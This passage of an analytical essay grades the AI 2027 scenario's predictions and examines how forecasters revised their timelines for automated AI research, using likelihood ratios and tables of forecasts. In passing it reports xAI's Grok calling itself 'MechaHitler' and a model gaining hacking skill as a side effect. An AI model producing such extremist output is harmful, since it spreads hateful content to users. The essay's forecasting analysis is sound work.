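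Several optimistic forecasts come due this month. David Patterson said there was "zero chance" of not having AGI by the end of 2026, and defined AGI as AI capable of doing all jobs. Unless such AI arrives within weeks, his forecast will get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. The researcher known as Davidad guessed that AI would probably have closed the loop of self-improvement in algorithms by December 2026. METR's finding that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers is evidence against his guess, though "closed" can be interpreted in different ways.

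Cautious forecasters have made errors too. In 2023 Taylor expected that a certain word puzzle, or something close to it, would still be too hard for AI in 2025, and later marked this prediction false. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. That was probably too low, though the bottom of METR's range would fall within Greenblatt's.

Sceptics' records are hard to compare with AI 2027's because the sceptics made far fewer predictions. Marcus made one numerical prediction, while Kokotajlo and colleagues made dozens. Someone who predicts only that a dramatic event won't happen this year will usually be right, even if it happens the year after. A slower scenario with its own monthly figures for benchmarks, revenue and research speed would allow a proper comparison.

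### Weaknesses of the grades

AI 2027 has graded its own predictions, which creates both a motive and many opportunities to be lenient. The grades for its numerical predictions don't look lenient. It published a spreadsheet, chose a lower average than it could have, and kept a starting estimate that hurt its score. The grades for its predictions in words are looser, because those predictions can be partly right.

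In the story, coding agents in 2025 take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and make substantial changes on their own. The project found that agents were not used especially heavily through Slack, but judged that "the spirit of the prediction is correct". In the story, chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 also no longer occur, but xAI's Grok called itself MechaHitler in July 2025. The project lists this as only a potential counterexample because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted, and Grok's was partly prompted.

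Another prediction put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the project estimates the real gap at zero to two months. One reader asked which company was supposed to be in the lead, since different companies are ahead at different things. Each of these judgements is defensible, but a stricter grader would split every sentence into separate claims, count the Slack claim and the size of the lead as misses, and have someone outside the project grade the MechaHitler case.

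Easy predictions also raise the total. The written list of rules for models in the story already existed when AI 2027 was published, and the forecasts for August 2025 looked only four months ahead. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* doubted that even a hardened sceptic of the scenario would have been much further off. The survey of 421 people provides a partial baseline for 2025. Respondents predicted a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual figure was 81%, so they were too optimistic as well. They also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half, while AI 2027 came within about 10% on OpenAI's. On this evidence, AI 2027's forecasts were no worse than the respondents' on benchmarks and better on revenue.

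A pace multiplier can also make a failing scenario look merely slow. If an indicator keeps pace with the scenario for a year and then stops advancing for good, its pace after two years is 0.5. That implies it will take twice as long as predicted to reach the forecast level, when in fact it will never get there. Graders can guard against this by measuring the pace over the latest six months as well as since April 2025. The two figures will be equal if progress is steadily slow, but the recent one will fall to zero if progress has stopped.

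The largest weakness of the scoring so far is that the decisive part of the story hasn't happened yet. Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something more complicated make similar predictions until very capable AI exists. Lifland disagreed, saying that careful observers could find plenty of evidence before then. METR's November report supports him, since an AI speed-up of 1.7 surprised even forecasters with short timelines. But Second Thoughts is right about most of the predictions graded so far. One sceptic in the *Checking in on AI-2027* discussion accepted nearly everything in the story before Agent-2. He thought Agent-2 could nearly do AI research without people, and he mostly did not expect to see it.

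Matthew Barnett takes this further in a prediction that Taylor recorded. He expects AI 2027 to look roughly correct "based on vibes" until around 2029, but he does not expect American economic growth to exceed 15% in any year through 2029, or the share of people in the labour force to fall by more than half. If he is right, the scenario could keep scoring well for two more years and still be wrong about the transformation it describes.

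## How much the evidence should change a forecast

A scenario can stay on schedule until its most important step and then miss it, so early accuracy doesn't settle how much anyone should change their forecast. AI 2027 is a useful case because its forecasters publish their dates and revise them often. They moved the dates later during 2025, then earlier three times in 2026.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

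The table gives the median dates of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The milestones vary, because the authors didn't always forecast the same one.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
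| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo moved his forecast back in 2025 because of better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than he had expected, according to the *AI 2027 Update* (2026) by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's timelines forecast. Some slippage is normal. Someone who always gives powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving within the next year has a median arrival date about 6.6 years away, and that date moves back a year every year even if they make no mistake. But the authors' own forecasts never treated arrival during 2025 as likely, so normal slippage explains little of the change.

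The AI Futures Project's more cautious model of December 2025 probably mattered more. Its dates were later partly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated, and METR's November estimate contradicts that assumption. If the estimate is right, part of the latest change just reverses an earlier one.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, mainly because time horizons were doubling faster. It also cited sales of coding agents such as Claude Code, whose annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. It gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated research even sooner than the project did. If nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people do expect one must count in its favour. But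 it should count very little, because such people would almost certainly exist either way. If there is a 99% chance of finding them when an Automated Coder will arrive by 2029 and a 90% chance when it won't, finding them should raise a 50% forecast to about 52%.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar change of mind. Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 exceeded the forecaster's expectations, then Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. In demonstrations, AI completed software tasks that would take people months or years, when the results were easy to check. The two groups judged the same few models, and Kokotajlo partly defers to Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be.

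In August, Brendan Halstead's median forecast for an Automated Coder was January 2029, between those of his two co-authors. Lifland and colleagues had estimated how capable an Automated Coder must be in three ways, using time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, and found it encouraging that all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the inputs without first working out the dates. But the group conceded that they might have subconsciously steered towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs. All three methods also use the same larger model, so a mistake in it would shift all the dates together.

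Lifland and Halstead both adjusted the model's dates by hand. Lifland moved his later to allow for unnoticed mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. Both were mostly guarding against dates that were too early, but three months later the model's dates looked too late.

### Slower forecasts

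FutureSearch disagreed with its co-authors from the start. It expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to delay a superhuman coder until 2032. In April 2026 it moved the date to 2031.

Much of what impressed FutureSearch was political. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, then declared the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after a dispute over its limits on military use. A federal judge blocked the designation. In the story, the government also works closely with the leading company and grows suspicious of people who care about AI safety. Claude Mythos Preview had become very good at hacking as a side effect of getting better at code, as Agent-1 does. These matches reflect well on the authors' judgement of politics and security, but they could all happen even if a superhuman coder didn't arrive until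 2035, so shifting the forecast by one year seems about right.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reaches a similar date. The model treats coding and research taste as a single skill, so it can forecast when an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive but not the takeoff afterwards, which superhuman taste could speed up. METR published it in February and suggested that rough estimates of uplift could narrow the range of dates much more than time horizons do. Nine months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic included an estimate related to uplift.

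On Metaculus in late July, about 1,800 forecasters put "weakly general AI" in August 2028, and about 1,900 put the "first general AI system" in October 2032. These questions can resolve only after somebody runs the tests, so the dates may lag behind what AI can do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered in April and May, gave the latest date. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The 2050 date therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the 80% chance of that by the even chance of arrival by 2050 gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, so the experts' unconditional median is later.

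| Forecaster | When in 2026 | What arrives | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's simpler model | February | 99% automation of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| FutureSearch | April | Superhuman coder | 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
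| Metaculus | July | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July | First general AI system | October 2032 |

The Institute's demanding definition of AGI could add years to its date, but not two decades if AI 2027 is right about what follows a SAR, so the disagreement is mostly real. But every forecast in the table predates METR's report on Anthropic, so the table doesn't show how these forecasters would respond to it.

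### What a surprising result is worth

A result should change a belief only to the extent that it was more probable under one view than under its rival. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the result if the fast view is right) / (chance of the result if the slow view is right).

The odds on the fast view after the result equal the earlier odds times this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the result is not evidence, however dramatic it looks.

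In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the authors' models, put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%, so 4% is a generous figure for a slow view. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a faster view put the chance at 40% and that a reader began with 25% belief in that view. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so observing the speed-up raises the reader's odds on the faster view from 1:3 to 10:3, a probability of about 77%.

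But nobody observed the acceleration directly. METR published an estimate, and an estimate can be too high. What matters is how often the slow view would lead to a report like METR's, including by mistake. If that is 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 2 and belief rises to 40%. To get from 4% to 20%, METR's methods would have to give a reading this high in one in six of the cases where the true speed-up was smaller. (Errors at that rate would also produce some of these reports under the fast view, raising its 40% to 50% and the final belief to about 45%.)

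The next table varies the starting belief and the chance of METR's report if the slow view is true. It keeps the chance of the report at 40% if the fast view is true.

| Belief in the fast view beforehand | 4% under the slow view | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 31% | 18% | 10% |
| 25% | 77% | 57% | 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 91% | 80% | 67% | 50% |

Two people can therefore read the same report carefully and reach probabilities of 18% and 91%. Much of the argument since November has been about which column is right.

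Some evidence favors the 20% column. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up compared with a single straight trend since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. Those models came from a new training method that people developed without needing AI to run the research. One such step in about three years suggests, very roughly, a 28% chance of another in any given year. For that step to produce a false signal, METR would also have to mistakenly credit AI with most of the speedup. If the chance of that mistake were 60%, the chance of both would be about 17%.

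On 18 November, eight days after the new AI 2027 forecast was published, OpenAI released data showing only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a metric similar to METR's main one, Mother Jones reports. Suppose, again for illustration, that this result had a 30% chance under the fast view and a 60% chance under the slow one. The probability of the fast view would then fall from 77% to about 63%, or from 40% back to its starting point of 25%. OpenAI's autumn pause may have slowed its progress, though. If so, the two chances should be closer together, and the result should change the forecast less.

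### The November extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues extended several recent trends to see when each would reach a SAR, then compared the dates with those from a filtered version of their model, rather than using Bayes' rule in this simple form.

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| AI's help with research grows by a rising factor with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
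| Anthropic's automation levels continue their trend | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported uplift grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The research-taste line is the most interesting because it gives 2027 without a feedback loop, assuming only that progress continues at its recent speed. The ECI method gives December if the staff surveys are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier and all the acceleration has come since. The self-report line is the slowest. Lifland and colleagues think its exponential is probably too cautious, but that the self-reports may be too optimistic.

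Most of these methods depend on Anthropic's recent progress or on what it has published about its own work. If the company was mainly catching up with its rivals, several of the dates would be wrong for the same reason. The agreement between the dates is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the data came from different companies.

The filtered model in the last row warrants more caution. It keeps only the runs with a speed-up that large by November, which were fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulated runs. The February date therefore comes from combinations of inputs that the forecasters had considered extreme.

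Filtering also treats METR's estimate as exact. Another method keeps every run and weights it by how likely METR would have been to publish this estimate if that run were true. Here is an invented example with 100 runs.

| True speed-up from AI | Runs | Chance of METR's estimate | Share after filtering | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 80 | 5% | 0% | 45% |
| 1.4 | 16 | 20% | 0% | 36% |
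| 1.7 | 4 | 40% | 100% | 18% |

Weighting more than quadruples the fastest runs' share of the probability, but the slower runs keep most of it. The two methods would agree if the measurement were very precise, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 was wide, so they could differ a lot here.

Lifland and colleagues also tried adding a second filter, a speed-up of 1.2 in May. AI's contribution would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. This growth is fast, but slower than in a typical run that passes only the November filter, so adding the May filter moves the SAR later.

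Overall, they forecast that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down by much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arriving before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

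### Replies since 10 November

*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the economist-style objection to the TED-AI figure. Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but he grew uncomfortable with the conclusions people were drawing from them. METR measured how far AI speeds up AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt that an AI good at research would soon be good at everything, because it might need data that is slow to collect in some fields. The report's likelihood ratio on that point is about 1.

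The evidence can still raise the chance of TED-AI indirectly. If it raises someone's estimate of the chance of a SAR in 2027 from 20% to 60%, and they think a SAR would have a 30% chance of leading to TED-AI before the year ends, their estimate for TED-AI rises from 6% to 18%. To reach 50%, the middle of the authors' range, they would have to raise that 30% to 83%. Lifland has argued that early automation makes a fast takeoff more likely, so the 30% should rise somewhat too, but METR didn't measure by how much.

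Tadepalli also suspects that much of the acceleration came from computing power used for experiments rather than training runs. If AI caused 40% of Anthropic's extra pace instead of 80%, it would have sped Anthropic up by a factor of about 1.36, which is far less surprising than 1.7.

Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks anyone who needed METR's report to change their mind had been ignoring what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

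Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, is at the other end. He saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls that timing an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes, most of whom think these events are more likely a few years away.

Naam objects to the evidence itself. He considers the low success rates on OpenAI's and Google's own tasks a better guide than benchmark trends, and calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to withhold METR's best data while saying that it may soon double its pace of progress. His figures are stronger evidence against a SAR in 2027 than against a 1.7-fold speed-up, because a SAR, unlike an assistant, has to work without people.

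Reliance on a single, partly redacted report from METR is a serious weakness. A forecaster can test for it by redoing the forecast without the report. The August forecasts approximate this because they predate the report. Kokotajlo's forecast for SAR was then the end of 2028, and Lifland's was about 2030. Lifland's median has since moved about three years, and METR's report was the biggest single cause but not the only one. Mowshowitz's *AI #190* reported in mid-October, three weeks before METR published, that timelines to recursive self-improvement kept shrinking.

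### Responding or overreacting

It can be reasonable to revise a forecast often, and a forecaster who never changed theirs during 2026 would have ignored a lot of evidence. But good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to shorten their timeline next month has reason to shorten it now.

AI 2027 shortened its timeline in April, August and November. Three moves in the same direction suggest that each was too small, as Mowshowitz complains. But Kokotajlo and Lifland each pushed their forecasts later in 2025 and then took back about a year and a half of that delay the next spring, which looks more like overreaction. So few changes can't settle the matter, and a run of real surprises would produce the same pattern even if every revision were the right size.

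A better test uses probabilities for one fixed event, such as a SAR by the end of 2027. If a forecaster starts at probability *p* and updates correctly until the answer is known, then on average

sum of (each change)² = *p*(1 − *p*).

If someone starts at 30%, the squared changes in their forecast should add up to 0.21 on average. If their forecast goes from 30% to 20%, 40% and 60%, then drops to zero when the event doesn't happen, the squared changes add up to 0.45, more than twice the average. One such path doesn't prove that the forecaster overreacted, because surprises do occur. If the average total were that high across dozens of unrelated questions, the forecaster would be overreacting. A total well below the expected average would suggest that they were changing their forecasts too little.

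Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. In a pilot by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters made predictions conditional on hypothetical test results. One question asked how likely the rate of AI progress was to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. If that result occurs, anyone can compare how much a forecaster's estimate changes with how much they said it would.

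Kokotajlo did something similar informally in spring 2025. He said that if time horizons were already growing at an accelerating rate, this would be clear by the summer and he would shorten his timeline. He lengthened it over the rest of that year, so his updates at least did not always go in the same direction.

It would also help if each revision listed how many months each reason had contributed. The April update mixed new measurements with changed judgements about old ones, and only the new measurements were new evidence. For November, the forecasters could state now how they would change their forecast if the next assessment put AI's contribution at 1.3. Moving the date back towards 2030 would be a sign that they respond to evidence in both directions, while keeping it in 2027 would need an explanation that they hadn't devised after seeing the result.

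### Tests for 2027

Waiting will provide evidence even if nobody publishes anything. Someone who gives a SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, with half of that before July, should lower the chance for the rest of the year to 43% (0.3/0.7) if none has arrived by July. The filtered model is easier to test because half of its runs reach a SAR by February. If March begins without one, a reader who gave equal odds to that model and to a view with only a 5% chance of a SAR by then should lower the model's probability from 50% to 34%. Both changes should be smaller in practice, because companies may keep a SAR secret for a while.

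The speed-up from AI should become easier to interpret as the views' predictions diverge. In the story, the research multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, which implies an overall speed-up of 5.5 if half of normal progress comes from chips. METR's November range extended about a factor of 1.5 either side of its estimate. With errors of that size, a true speed-up of 5.5 would be estimated at 3.6 or more, and a true speed-up of 1.7 at 2.6 or less, so a single assessment next summer could tell them apart. That assessment could come from OpenAI as well as Anthropic, since OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

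Revenue is a weaker test because forecasters with different timelines can expect similar growth. In August, Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo expected the leading company's revenue to be growing five- to sevenfold a year, even though their medians for an Automated Coder were more than two years apart. A single quarter can also easily mislead, since Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and picked up again after Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #192*.

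In the final table, the fast column uses the dates in AI 2027 except where an entry is marked as the authors' later forecast. The slower column extends steady trends and takes its milestones from Lifland's August forecast and FutureSearch. The sceptical column follows Lunt, who published few numbers. The time horizons in the slower column and all the revenue figures are calculated from published growth rates, with revenue starting from Anthropic's third quarter of 2026.

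| Observation | AI 2027 or its authors | Slower view | Sceptical view | Ambiguous result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 120 hours | 11 to 21 hours | Longer than in 2025, mainly on simple, well-specified tasks | An interval that includes both 20 and 120 hours |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2027 | Over a working year since March | 90 to 210 hours | As above | Long horizons only where a program can check the work |
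| Leading company's annualised revenue, third quarter of 2027 | About $340–470 billion (authors' growth rate) | $200–270 billion (OpenAI's usual growth rate) | No figure, but wide agreement that language models are reaching a plateau | $270–340 billion, or sales limited by a chip shortage |
| AI-attributable acceleration, June 2027 | About 5.5 | No more than about 1.7 | No meaningful self-improvement | 2.6 to 3.6, or a rise at only one company |
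| Work without human help | All coding from March, all AI research from August | More than in 2026, but people still direct research | AI doesn't outperform most coders or AI researchers | Anthropic's automation index nears 100% while staff still supervise |
| SAR during 2027 | Likely (authors, November) | No, about 2030 | No, people still do part of AI research | A company claims one without outside confirmation, or a deliberate slowdown intervenes |
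| TED-AI before 2028 | 35–65% (authors, November) | No, even a superhuman coder takes until 2031 | No, superintelligence is still a word for the future | AI can do 95% of remote jobs but not all white-collar work |
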